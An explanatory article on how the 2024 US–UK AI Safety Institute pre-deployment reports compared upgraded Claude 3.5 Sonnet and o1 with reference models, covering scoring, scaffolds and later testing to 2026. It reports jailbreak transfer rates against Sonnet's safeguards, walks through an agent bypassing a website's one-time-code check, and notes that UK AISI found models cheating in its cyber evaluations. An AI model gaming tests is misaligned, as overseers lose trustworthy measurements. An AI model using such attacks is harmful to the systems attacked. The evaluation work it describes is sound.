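# Comparing a new AI model with earlier ones before release: the method of the 2024 US–UK joint reports

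## What the two joint reports were

A pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI model before its developer releases it to the public. In the autumn of 2024, two government bodies, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) and the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), jointly carried out two such evaluations. Their report of 19 November 2024 covers an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. Their report of 18 December 2024 covers o1, a model from OpenAI. Both reports are technical and run to more than thirty pages. Anthropic had released the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. The institutes called the two versions "old" and "new", but "June Sonnet" and "upgraded Sonnet" are clearer names.

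For each report, the institutes gave the new model and several older ones the same tests and compared the scores. They did not set in advance a level of capability that would trigger any action, and they did not judge whether the new model was safe. The results are differences between models, and it takes some care to work out what a developer or government can conclude from these differences when making a decision.

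### The institutes and their access

The American and British governments announced their institutes in November 2023. US AISI was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency inside the US Department of Commerce. UK AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Unreleased models are kept on their developers' servers, so both institutes needed the developers' consent to test them.

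The UK was the first to get companies' consent to testing. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, firms including OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed to a voluntary scheme under which safety institutes could test new models before release, The Independent reported. By the following autumn, UK AISI had conducted several pre-deployment tests, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The US made written agreements with individual companies. On 29 August 2024, NIST announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each memorandum set out how US AISI would receive the company's major new models before and after their public release. NIST also planned to work with UK AISI to give the two companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

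The institutes had already agreed to work together in a memorandum of 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), they intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, exchange staff and information, and perform at least one joint test on a "publicly accessible model". The two exercises of late 2024 went further than the planned joint test, because neither model was available to the public when it was tested.

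"Pre-deployment" refers only to the testing, and both reports were published after the models were released. Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet on 22 October 2024, four weeks before the November report, and OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, thirteen days before the December report. The companies received the initial findings before release, but outsiders could read them only once the models were in use. This limited how much the published comparison could inform anyone's view on whether the models should be released.

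### What each report covered

Three domains appear in both reports: biological capabilities, cyber capabilities, and software and AI development. The first two are there because the same skill can be used for good or harm. A model that helps a laboratory work with a pathogen may help someone misuse it, and a model that finds flaws in software is useful both to people who fix them and to people who break in. The third is there because an AI system that cannot complete a task on its own may still help someone build or improve other software that can, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a summary of the November report.

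The November report has a fourth domain, the efficacy of safeguards, in which the institutes tested jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer requests it ought to refuse. The December report does not cover this domain. The institutes tested a version of o1 that lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public version, so attacking its safeguards would have revealed little about the released product.

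US AISI and UK AISI each ran their own tests for the joint reports, and they worked together on improving the methods and interpreting the findings. The reports therefore give two sets of scores for cyber and software, one from each institute, but only US AISI's scores for biology. Both reports include a notice that UK AISI "is not publishing its findings in this domain at this time", without giving a reason, so readers cannot tell whether UK AISI's biology results agreed with US AISI's.

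For the December report, US AISI also had help from other US government agencies. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the cyber tests, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. The cyber experts read transcripts of the models at work and gave opinions on how difficult and realistic the tasks were, which can't be judged from an automatic score.

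### The order of work

The institutes had access to each model for what they called a limited period before release, and they followed the same basic order each time. Staff first ran the model on a development set, a group of practice tasks, and read the results by hand. They looked for anything other than a lack of ability that had held the model back, such as a confusing prompt or a fault in the test environment. They adjusted prompts and environments to fix these problems, then ran the full set of evaluations, reviewed the results and wrote them up. During the November review, they also corrected a small number of bugs in the test tasks.

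Practice tasks have to be separate from test tasks because, if staff adjust a prompt until the model passes a particular task, the result partly measures their adjustments. UK AISI, for instance, tuned its cyber set-up for o1 on separate challenges in the same format as the test challenges.

In the December exercise, the early version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, and some issues remained after the first full run. Staff returned to the development set to make the bugs rarer, then reran all the evaluations. The December findings come from this rerun, which is probably fairer to o1 than the first run would have been. However, o1 had two rounds of repairs, while the November procedure for upgraded Sonnet had one.

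US AISI and UK AISI (2024) argued that making these repairs iteratively brings the test closer to real use, in which people learn over months how to get good work out of a model. They also acknowledged a limit on their results. Real users have far more time than the institutes had, and will probably find techniques that raise performance above anything in the reports.

### Terms for reading the scores

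A reference model is an already released model that evaluators give the same tests as the new one, so that they can compare the scores. June Sonnet, which people had been using for four months, was a reference model for upgraded Sonnet. A similar score from the two models suggests that the ability was already available.

Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools, agent design and repeated attempts to bring out what a model can do. For example, staff gave o1 a simple way to recover from its own errors, which could change its scores without changing the model itself.

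Much of that work goes into the agent scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and act in repeated steps. A language model by itself only produces text. The institutes' scaffold sent the model a prompt that defined the task, described the available tools and listed all the steps so far. The model proposed the next action. The scaffold turned that proposal into a command, ran it inside a sealed-off virtual computer, added the output to the record and sent the longer prompt back. In a cyber task, for example, the model might propose listing the files on a machine, and the next prompt would include that list. The loop continued until the model reached the goal or ran out of its allotted steps. Depending on the task, the tools included a command line, a Python interpreter, a file editor and a program for taking compiled software apart.

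Pass@N is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in N attempts. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, so it better indicates how far a user could rely on the model. The institutes used Pass@N for tasks where a user could easily check whether the agent had succeeded, since such a user can keep trying until something works. This makes it closer to what a patient attacker could get out of the model. In the December report, US AISI gave each model ten attempts at each of 40 public hacking challenges, and o1 solved the one named "noisy-crc" in a single attempt out of ten. That success adds 2.5 percentage points to o1's total under Pass@10, but only 0.25 points under Pass@1.

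The standard error is the expected size of the chance error in an average score. The institutes took the score on each task, computed the standard deviation of those scores (how widely they spread around their average), and divided by the square root of the number of tasks. In December they divided by the square root of that number minus one, which hardly matters with 40 tasks. On the hacking challenges o1 had a Pass@10 score of 45%, or 18 tasks out of 40. Every task then counts as either 1 or 0, and the calculation is short:

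standard deviation = √(0.45 × 0.55) ≈ 0.50

standard error = 0.50 ÷ √39 ≈ 0.08

US AISI therefore printed the score as 45.0 ± 8.0. Most of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. If the benchmark had consisted of 40 other challenges of the same kind, o1 could easily have scored several points higher or lower. A different agent design might also have changed the scores, as the institutes pointed out in December, but the standard error does not account for this.

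### What the institutes declined to claim

Near the start of both reports, the institutes told readers not to take the results as an indication of whether any AI system "is safe or appropriate for release". They explained that the tests covered a small number of domains, the methods were still changing, and the model tested was a pre-release version whose successor might behave differently. The most important reason is that the size and probability of a risk depend on things that no capability test measures. In the cyber chapter of the December report, for example, the institutes noted that whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders depends partly on factors outside the model.

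Although the reports are full of comparisons, the institutes also cautioned that they had compared several systems only to aid scientific interpretation and research, and that this "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities". However, NIST wrote in the summaries on its website that the institutes had compared the models to assess the new model's "relative capability improvements". The two statements seem to conflict, since it is hard to see how anyone could assess a relative improvement without comparing capabilities.

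Part of the disclaimer is ordinary caution from government bodies that do not want to endorse a commercial product. But the institutes also warned that a scaffold may suit one model better than another for reasons that have little to do with ability, and that giving every model the same number of attempts and messages ignores differences in what the models cost to run. The most sensible reading is that the reference scores help readers interpret the new model's score, but the institutes did not vouch for the ranking. How reliable the ranking is depends on how large those two effects were in a given test.

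### The testing programme in 2026

Both institutes have since been renamed. UK AISI became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then UK technology secretary, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. US AISI became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). It was renamed again in the autumn of 2026, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

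American testing has grown. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for evaluation before and after release. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements, which MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identifies as the August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators could examine the underlying capability.

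The public now sees much less of this work. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, reported, based on unnamed sources, that CAISI had been told to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. AP reported in November 2026 that the center had stopped publishing its research, that Congress had begun asking why in August, and that the center had no permanent leader. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials also told AP that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

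CAISSI still publishes some work, but not reports that name a leading model and give its scores. On 16 October 2026, it and two other agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents in AI training and testing (The Vanguard USA, *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*). The company Scale AI has also released a chemistry benchmark that it developed with the center (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). The White House has not filled the gap either. In August 2026 it finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), but a month later it had still not released the text (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

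The two institutes are not known to have published a joint pre-deployment report after December 2024. This is weak evidence that joint testing stopped, because CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations includes work on unreleased models, and some of those evaluations could have been joint without the public knowing.

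## Choosing the earlier models to compare with

For the November report, US AISI and UK AISI chose three reference models: June Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o (the version of 6 August 2024), and o1-preview, an early version of o1 that OpenAI released on 12 September. In December, when o1 was the new model, the institutes kept all three and added upgraded Sonnet. The December report refers to "three similar reference models" but lists four, probably because someone added to the list without updating the number.

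The institutes gave two reasons for comparing a new model with earlier ones. First, several similar models were already available, so the new model's likely impact depends partly on what people could do without it. Second, models that had been public for months could serve as "a point of reference" for considering real-world effects. In November they gave the second reason only for June Sonnet and GPT-4o, since o1-preview was less than six weeks old when Anthropic released upgraded Sonnet. By December they counted o1-preview among the established models, and upgraded Sonnet was the recent one.

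All four reference models came from Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that had signed agreements with US AISI. Neither report includes a model from Google or any open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download). The strongest reference model in a test may therefore not have been the strongest model on the market.

### Three questions, three baselines

Comparing a model with its developer's previous one shows what has changed. This is most useful for checking whether old precautions still work, and both institutes used June Sonnet as the only reference in their November safeguards tests. UK AISI took a jailbreak it had developed against June Sonnet and tried it on upgraded Sonnet without retuning it. The share of compliant answers to a public set of harmful requests fell from 98.7% to 77.8%. A second attack became more effective (25.0% to 35.7%), and a third became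 less effective (53% to 19%, counting any success in 20 attempts). GPT-4o's scores could not have shown whether known attacks on Anthropic's model still worked after the upgrade. However, US AISI and UK AISI warned that a lower score may only mean that an attack tuned to the old model transfers badly, not that the new model is harder to attack.

Comparing a new model only with its predecessor is a poor guide to what the release adds to the market, because a large improvement may only bring the developer level with its rivals. In UK AISI's general reasoning tests, the upgraded Sonnet scored 47% and the June Sonnet 29%. GPT-4o scored 35%, so a third of Sonnet's 18-point gain only matched what an existing rival could already do.

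Comparing the new model with the **strongest available model** shows what people can do with it that they could not do before. This baseline matters for marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Someone who wants to break into a computer can try several models, though, so the best single competitor may understate what was already possible. On Cybench, a benchmark of 40 public hacking challenges, o1 solved 18. The two best reference models solved 14 each, but the four reference models together solved 15. o1 solved three challenges that none of the four had solved, all in cryptography. In November, upgraded Sonnet had solved 13 challenges, each of which at least one reference model had also solved.

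If a new model performs about as well as one that the public has used for months without obvious harm, that is some reassurance. The institutes chose suitable models for this comparison, but the argument also needs evidence about how people used the older model, and neither report provides any. US AISI listed observing real use and misuse as one opportunity for future work. June Sonnet had also been public for only four months, and misuse can go unnoticed.

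One model can serve as more than one baseline. In the November report, June Sonnet was the predecessor, an established product and the highest-scoring reference in most tests. The roles were more separate in the December report, where o1-preview was the predecessor, upgraded Sonnet was often the strongest competitor, and June Sonnet and GPT-4o had the longest records of use.

### Which model took which test

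The reference models did not all take the same tests. "US" and "UK" below indicate which institute ran each one.

| Test | References in November | References in December |
|---|---|---|
| LAB-Bench, biology questions (US) | June Sonnet, o1-preview, GPT-4o | Several, not listed by name in the text |
| Cybench, 40 hacking challenges (US) | June Sonnet, o1-preview, GPT-4o | June Sonnet, upgraded Sonnet, o1-preview, GPT-4o |
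| 47 hacking challenges (UK) | June Sonnet, GPT-4o | June Sonnet, upgraded Sonnet, o1-preview |
| MLAgentBench, machine-learning engineering (US) | June Sonnet, GPT-4o | June Sonnet, upgraded Sonnet, o1-preview, GPT-4o |
| Software, machine learning and general reasoning (UK) | June Sonnet, GPT-4o | June Sonnet, upgraded Sonnet, o1-preview |
| Safeguards (both) | June Sonnet | Not tested |

The November report gives no o1-preview scores for MLAgentBench or any of the UK results. The December report leaves GPT-4o out of both UK AISI's discussion of its hacking challenges and its table of software and reasoning scores. The institutes wrote only that they "variously compare" the models and did not explain the gaps. Cost may have been one reason, because each added reference model has to attempt every task several times. In December, for example, US AISI decided against running each of 600 biology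 questions 20 times, on o1 or the reference models, because of the expense.

Leaving out a weak model matters little. The table shows all four references taking two of the December tests, and GPT-4o came last in both, so its scores would probably not have changed the UK comparisons much. The absence of o1-preview in November matters more, because it was the top reference in MLAgentBench and general reasoning in December.

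### The "best reference model"

In the summary of each domain, the institutes usually compared the new model's score with that of "the best reference model evaluated", often without naming it. They picked the best reference separately for each test, and the table below adds the names. UK AISI graded its hacking challenges by the skill they require. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer with little knowledge of security, and an "apprentice" has one to three years of experience in the field.

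| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best reference, November | o1 | Best reference, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 32.5% | 35% (June Sonnet and o1-preview) | 45% | 35% (upgraded Sonnet and o1-preview) |
| UK hacking, non-expert | 90% | 82% (June Sonnet) | 79% | 90% (upgraded Sonnet) |
| UK hacking, apprentice | 36% | 29% (June Sonnet) | 46% | 46% (upgraded Sonnet) |
| MLAgentBench | 57% | 48% (June Sonnet) | 48% | 49% (o1-preview) |
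| UK software engineering | 66% | 64% (June Sonnet) | 50% | 67% (upgraded Sonnet) |
| UK general reasoning | 47% | 35% (GPT-4o) | 57% | 58% (o1-preview) |

Two of these summary figures differ from the detailed results in the same reports. In the November table of scores, June Sonnet's MLAgentBench average is 46%. In the detailed December results, o1 scored 36% on the apprentice-level challenges, which would put it ten points below upgraded Sonnet instead of level with it.

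Upgraded Sonnet beat the best reference in five of the six rows and o1 did so in only one. These counts don't show that upgraded Sonnet was the bigger advance, because in December o1 had to beat upgraded Sonnet itself, and it also faced o1-preview in tests where upgraded Sonnet had not. A tiny difference can also decide which model counts as the best reference. In MLAgentBench, o1-preview averaged 0.487 and upgraded Sonnet averaged 0.486. Picking the highest of several noisy scores also tends to make the reference score slightly too high.

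The general reasoning results show how much the choice of earlier models can matter. In November, upgraded Sonnet led GPT-4o by 47% to 35%, but o1-preview was not in the comparison. In December, o1-preview had the highest score in this domain, 58%, one point above o1. UK AISI had changed the tests in between, so these scores don't establish that o1-preview was already well ahead of upgraded Sonnet in November.

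The November average covers six groups of tasks, such as answering questions by browsing the web, interpreting raw data and working out the profitability of different activities. For December, UK AISI added two more. In "Hypothesis Testing", the model has to work out what rule a function uses to return true or false. In "Agent Corrections", it reads a record of an agent's actions and finds the mistake. US AISI and UK AISI published a December score for every group, so it is possible to average the old and new groups separately:

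| General reasoning tasks, December scores | o1 | o1-preview | Upgraded Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six groups used in both reports | 56% | 50% | 50% |
| Two groups added in December | 62% | 81% | 51% |
| All eight groups | 57% | 58% | 50% |

On the original six groups, o1-preview and upgraded Sonnet were level. Including o1-preview in the November comparison would probably have cut upgraded Sonnet's 12-point lead over the best reference to roughly zero. In December, o1-preview's eight-point lead over upgraded Sonnet came almost entirely from the two new groups. Without them, o1 would have beaten o1-preview by six points. These estimates are approximate because UK AISI had also changed some of the tasks and the tools its agents could use.

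The November headline was correct for the models tested. But the "best reference model" depends on which models the evaluators included and which tasks they gave them, even though the phrase sounds like a fixed standard. Naming the model beside every score would have made this clear with little extra work. Running every reference model on every test would have been better still, but much more expensive.

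### A reference ahead of the new model: Kimi K3

In both 2024 reports, the institutes chose earlier models for comparison to find out whether a new model went beyond what was already available. A joint assessment from July 2026 has a different purpose. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, and outsiders could then run the model on their own machines.

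The institutes compared Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that they considered the most capable open-weight model for hacking as of June 2026, and with a group of leading American models. The American models were all closed-weight, meaning that their developers keep the parameters private.

The assessment used two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It measures how far a model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. "The Last Ones" is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network with about 20 machines. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The scores below come from the assessment and its charts, as reported in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by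 a wide margin*.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws taken to arbitrary code execution, of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones", of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable closed models had done so in six or seven of ten.

Kimi K3 was a clear step up from GLM-5.2, the strongest earlier model that anyone could download. The comparison with the American models showed that open-weight models were far behind the frontier. A reader who saw only the second comparison might think the release changed little, even though it made a more capable hacking tool available to the public.

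The institutes also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are active in the public versions. This is sensible for measuring capability, but it makes the reference models stronger than the products an attacker could use. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so the practical gap for an attacker is probably smaller than the difference between 32% and 76%.

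As Shen (2026) pointed out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, the assessment does not name the American models. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the comparison or check whether the same models took both tests. An average of several leading models is a lower bar than the best of them, so these gaps are not directly comparable with the "best reference" gaps of 2024. UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a selection of their tests. The simulated network also had no active defenders.

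CAISI had made a similar pair of comparisons for an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. It found the model only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese model CAISI had already evaluated, and still behind the leading American models.

Evaluators can also use older models to express a gap in months instead of points. In a separate analysis in July 2026, UK AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for the closed model that each one matched. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months before it, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In the simulated networks, it matched only the older Opus 4.5, a lag of about seven months. UK AISI treated the second figure as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer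 scenarios. This method needs a series of past models, including ones no longer considered strong. UK AISI planned to test Kimi K3 in the same way once its weights were public.

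## Giving every model the same tests

The same model can get very different scores on the same benchmark, depending on who runs it. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) introduced the 40 hacking challenges that US AISI later used, and tested eight models on them, including June Sonnet. Without step-by-step guidance, no model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. A few months later, June Sonnet solved a 20-minute challenge in seven of US AISI's ten attempts, and a 32-minute challenge in four of ten.

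The agent built by Zhang and colleagues kept only its last three responses and their results, while US AISI's agent had a record of every step so far. US AISI had also fixed bugs in some challenges. If the institutes had compared June Sonnet's score in the Cybench paper with their own score for upgraded Sonnet, part of the apparent improvement would have come from the change of agent. Rerunning the reference models under the same conditions as the new model avoids this mistake.

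### One attempt, step by step

The institutes' loop of prompt, action and result is known as ReAct, from "reasoning" and "acting". In a Cybench challenge called "motp", for example, the target is a website that asks for a password and a one-time code, and the model receives a copy of the site's source files. The model writes out some reasoning and ends with an action, such as opening the login file. The next prompt includes the file's contents, where the model may notice a username and password that someone left there.

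A few messages later, the model may find a flaw in the way the site checks the one-time code. It can then send a request that gets past the check and receive a secret piece of text called a flag. It submits the flag, and a program compares it with the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues had divided each challenge into smaller questions so that agents could earn partial credit, but US AISI counted only the flag.

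Automatic scoring is the same for every model, but it doesn't show how a model got the flag. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Someone therefore has to read at least some of the transcripts, as government experts did for the December report.

For Cybench, each agent worked in a version of Linux that comes with security tools. The scaffold stopped any command that ran for more than 180 seconds. According to US AISI and UK AISI, every model had ten attempts at each of the 40 challenges and up to 100 messages per attempt, with one tool call in each message.

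The institutes also used the same **temperature**, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. A language model produces text one token (a short piece of text) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, so repeated attempts at a task tend to be similar. At temperature 1 it picks at random according to those probabilities, so each attempt can be different.

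The institutes used temperature 1 for almost all tests because it had worked best in simple trials. When UK AISI tested in November whether agents would carry out harmful tasks, it used temperature 0 after seeing stronger performance at that setting. It therefore reported only single attempts for that test.

### The five test suites

**Cybench** draws its challenges from four professional-level hacking competitions held between 2022 and 2024. They include breaking weak encryption, attacking websites and taking compiled programs apart. The fastest human teams took from two minutes to almost 25 hours, depending on the challenge. The challenges are public, so a model may have seen some of them during training, and some models had more opportunity than others. Nearly half of the challenges came out after December 2023, which Zhang and colleagues give as the end of the training data for every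 model they tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

**UK AISI's 47 hacking challenges** also require the agent to find a flag. UK AISI took 15 from a public competition, and its own staff and outside experts wrote the other 32 privately, so a model is less likely to have seen them. The prompts include little information. For example, one gives only the address where the flag is hidden and asks the model to find it. In November, upgraded Sonnet did slightly worse on the private challenges than on the public ones. US AISI and UK AISI noted that this could be a sign that the model had already seen the public challenges, but there were few challenges and the two sets contained different kinds.

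**LAB-Bench** is a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical biology. US AISI used 1,166 questions from five of its eight categories: DNA and protein sequences, DNA cloning, laboratory protocols, figures, and tables. Models could use Python and some biology software for the sequence and cloning questions, because the human experts who answered them also had tools. Models had to choose an answer to every question.

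The format of the questions affected the scores. In December, US AISI rewrote 200 multiple-choice sequence questions so that models had to produce the answer themselves, and o1 and most reference models generally scored lower. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 instead of 379, and a list of options would probably have helped it correct some of them.

**MLAgentBench** asks an agent to improve a machine-learning program, for example one that identifies sea animals in underwater photographs. US AISI left out four of the 13 tasks because they had little or no usable starting code. It put the results of the others on a common scale:

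score = (agent's result − starting result) ÷ (best human result − starting result)

An agent scores 0% if it makes no improvement or submits nothing within the limit, and 100% if it matches the best human result. In November, US AISI gave each model five attempts per task, with up to 60 messages per attempt. In December, it allowed ten attempts, each lasting up to 100 messages or 120 minutes of tool use. The tool for submitting answers rejected early submissions, so a model could not stop after a quick first try.

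**UK AISI's software and reasoning tests** consist of groups of similar tasks, called task families. UK AISI adapted just over half of these families from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. In the software families, agents repair broken Linux servers or build a small web service. In the machine learning families, they look for bugs in a training run or remove duplicates from a large dataset. Many of the general reasoning tasks require browsing the web.

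UK AISI averaged the scores within each family, then averaged the families, so a family with one task counted as much as a family with a thousand. This affected o1's score. In "Bugged Tools", a family of 1,000 tasks in which the agent has to notice when a tool gives faulty output, o1 scored 24% and upgraded Sonnet 72%. That family accounts for about seven of the 17 points by which o1 trailed upgraded Sonnet in software engineering.

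### The headline scores

The table below repeats the scores of the new models and the best reference models. It also shows the results of UK AISI's machine-learning tests and what the institutes counted, which differs by row.

| Test | What the score counts | Upgraded Sonnet v. best reference (November) | o1 v. best reference (December) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solved at least once in ten attempts | 32.5% v. 35% | 45% v. 35% |
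| UK hacking, technical non-expert | Solved at least once in ten attempts | 90% v. 82% | 79% v. 90% |
| UK hacking, apprentice | Solved at least once in ten attempts | 36% v. 29% | 46% or 36% v. 46% |
| MLAgentBench | Average of single attempts | 57% v. 48% or 46% | 48% v. 49% |
| UK software engineering | Average of single attempts | 66% v. 64% | 50% v. 67% |
| UK machine learning | Average of single attempts | 5% v. 0% | 2% v. 2% |
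| UK general reasoning | Average of single attempts | 47% v. 35% | 57% v. 58% |

LAB-Bench is missing because the institutes published its main results as charts, without an overall score. In its summaries, NIST describes both new models as broadly comparable in biology to the reference models.

Two cells give alternative figures because the reports' summaries and detailed results disagree. For June Sonnet on MLAgentBench, the nine task scores in the November report average 46%, so that figure is probably right, although NIST repeats 48% on its website. Upgraded Sonnet's lead would then be 11 points instead of nine.

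The disagreement over o1's apprentice-level score is harder to resolve. NIST gives the lower figure, 36%, on its website. There were 13 challenges at this level, so solving six would give 46%, but no whole number would give 36%, since four would give 31% and five would give 38%. o1 also scored 36% on the apprentice-level challenges in finding vulnerabilities, so someone may have copied that figure by mistake.

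The arithmetic doesn't settle it, though, because the December report also gives three models an equally impossible score of 60% on a group of three challenges. In any case, the two figures are only about one challenge apart.

A shared test also needs tasks of the right difficulty, because a task separates models only if some solve it and others don't. In the December Cybench results, all five models solved the same 11 of the 40 challenges at least once, and no model solved any of another 22, so the ranking by Pass@10 depended on the remaining seven. UK AISI's machine-learning tasks were so hard that two models each scored 2%, which is almost no evidence of which was better.

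Tests can also become too easy to distinguish between models. By May 2026, UK AISI had found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its suite of narrow hacking tests. The suite had grown to 95 tasks in four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Scores still differed on the expert-level tasks, where GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Opus 4.7 48.6%.

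### How the number of attempts changes the ranking

A model that is erratic gains more from repeated attempts than one that is consistent. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a task in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the task at least once in *N* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose a test has two tasks. Model A always solves one and never solves the other, so it scores 50% however many attempts it gets. Model B has a 40% chance of solving either task on each attempt, so its expected score is 40% with one attempt per task and over 99% with ten, if one success is enough. The number of attempts allowed can therefore change which model scores higher, without any change in the models.

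Three of the comparisons in the reports changed order in this way:

| Test | New model, single attempts | Best reference, single attempts | New model, repeated attempts | Best reference, repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, November | 26.5% | 25.8% (o1-preview) | 32.5% | 35% (June Sonnet and o1-preview) |
| MLAgentBench, December | 47.7% | 48.7% (o1-preview) | 81.0% | 78.3% (o1-preview) |
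| UK tasks of under an hour, December | 55% | 60% (o1-preview) | 84% | 81% (upgraded Sonnet) |

On MLAgentBench, o1 scored slightly below o1-preview on a single attempt (0.477 against 0.487) but above it on the best of ten (0.810 against 0.783), partly because o1's results varied so much. In a task about making a language model run faster, o1 averaged 0.41 with a wide spread between attempts, while upgraded Sonnet averaged 0.09 with hardly any spread. Keeping the best of ten attempts on such a task helps o1 far more than it helps Sonnet.

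An evaluator could have reported either a small lead or a small deficit for o1 over o1-preview, depending on the scoring rule. The institutes used single attempts for the MLAgentBench headline result and ten attempts for the Cybench one. If they had used the best of ten attempts for both, o1 would have led on both. Every gap in this table is smaller than the standard error of either model's score, however, so the reversals don't establish that o1 is worse than o1-preview on one attempt and better on ten.

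The best-of-ten score is realistic for MLAgentBench because someone who trains a machine-learning model can measure how well each version works and keep the best of ten. The institutes also considered this score closer to realistic use, but it is slightly too high because US AISI picked the best attempt using the same data it used for the final score. An engineer would normally use separate data.

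Pass@10 can also hide a large difference in reliability. On "motp", US AISI and UK AISI recorded one success in ten attempts for o1 and six for one of the reference models, but Pass@10 counts both as solved. Of the three Cybench challenges that only o1 solved, it solved one in all ten attempts, another in three and the third in only one. o1's lead over the best reference model was ten points on Pass@10 and less than five on single attempts.

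Having a model answer each question several times can also affect its result on a multiple-choice test. On the 33 cloning questions in LAB-Bench, o1 scored below human experts when US AISI counted individual answers, but matched them when US AISI used the answer o1 gave most often in 20 trials.

### How the length of an attempt changes the ranking

Evaluators can also give a model more time within each attempt. For Cybench, US AISI drew a curve for each model showing the share of attempts that had succeeded after each message, up to 100. This required no extra tests, because US AISI already knew how many messages each successful attempt had taken.

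In November, US AISI and UK AISI concluded from the curves that allowing more than 100 messages might have only a modest effect. Upgraded Sonnet's success rate at 50 messages was less than one percentage point below its rate at 100. But cutting the limit to 15 would have significantly reduced every model's score.

That conclusion did not hold as well for o1. With few messages, o1 was no more efficient than the most efficient reference model, but it kept solving more challenges after the other models' curves had begun to flatten. Most of its lead on Cybench therefore comes from the later part of the attempt. A short message limit would have hidden that lead, and a limit above 100 might have widened it, but the curve stops at 100, so this is unknown.

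These curves are more reliable for finding where a message limit starts to matter than for predicting exact scores under a shorter limit. They count a success at message 60 as a failure at a limit of 50, but a model told it had only 50 messages might have worked differently and finished in time.

METR (2026) suggests that an evaluator can report the score alone, given a reasonable budget, if spending more hardly changes it. If the score keeps rising with spending, the measure has to take the spending into account. Under this rule, one number was enough for upgraded Sonnet on Cybench in November, but o1's result had to include the curve as well. When the two models are compared at 100 messages, upgraded Sonnet's score has almost levelled off while o1's is still rising.

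This problem has become much larger since 2024. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated attacks, one against a corporate network and one against an industrial control system. Each doubling of the computing power a model used during the task improved its performance by roughly the same amount, and the researchers saw no plateau at the budgets they tested.

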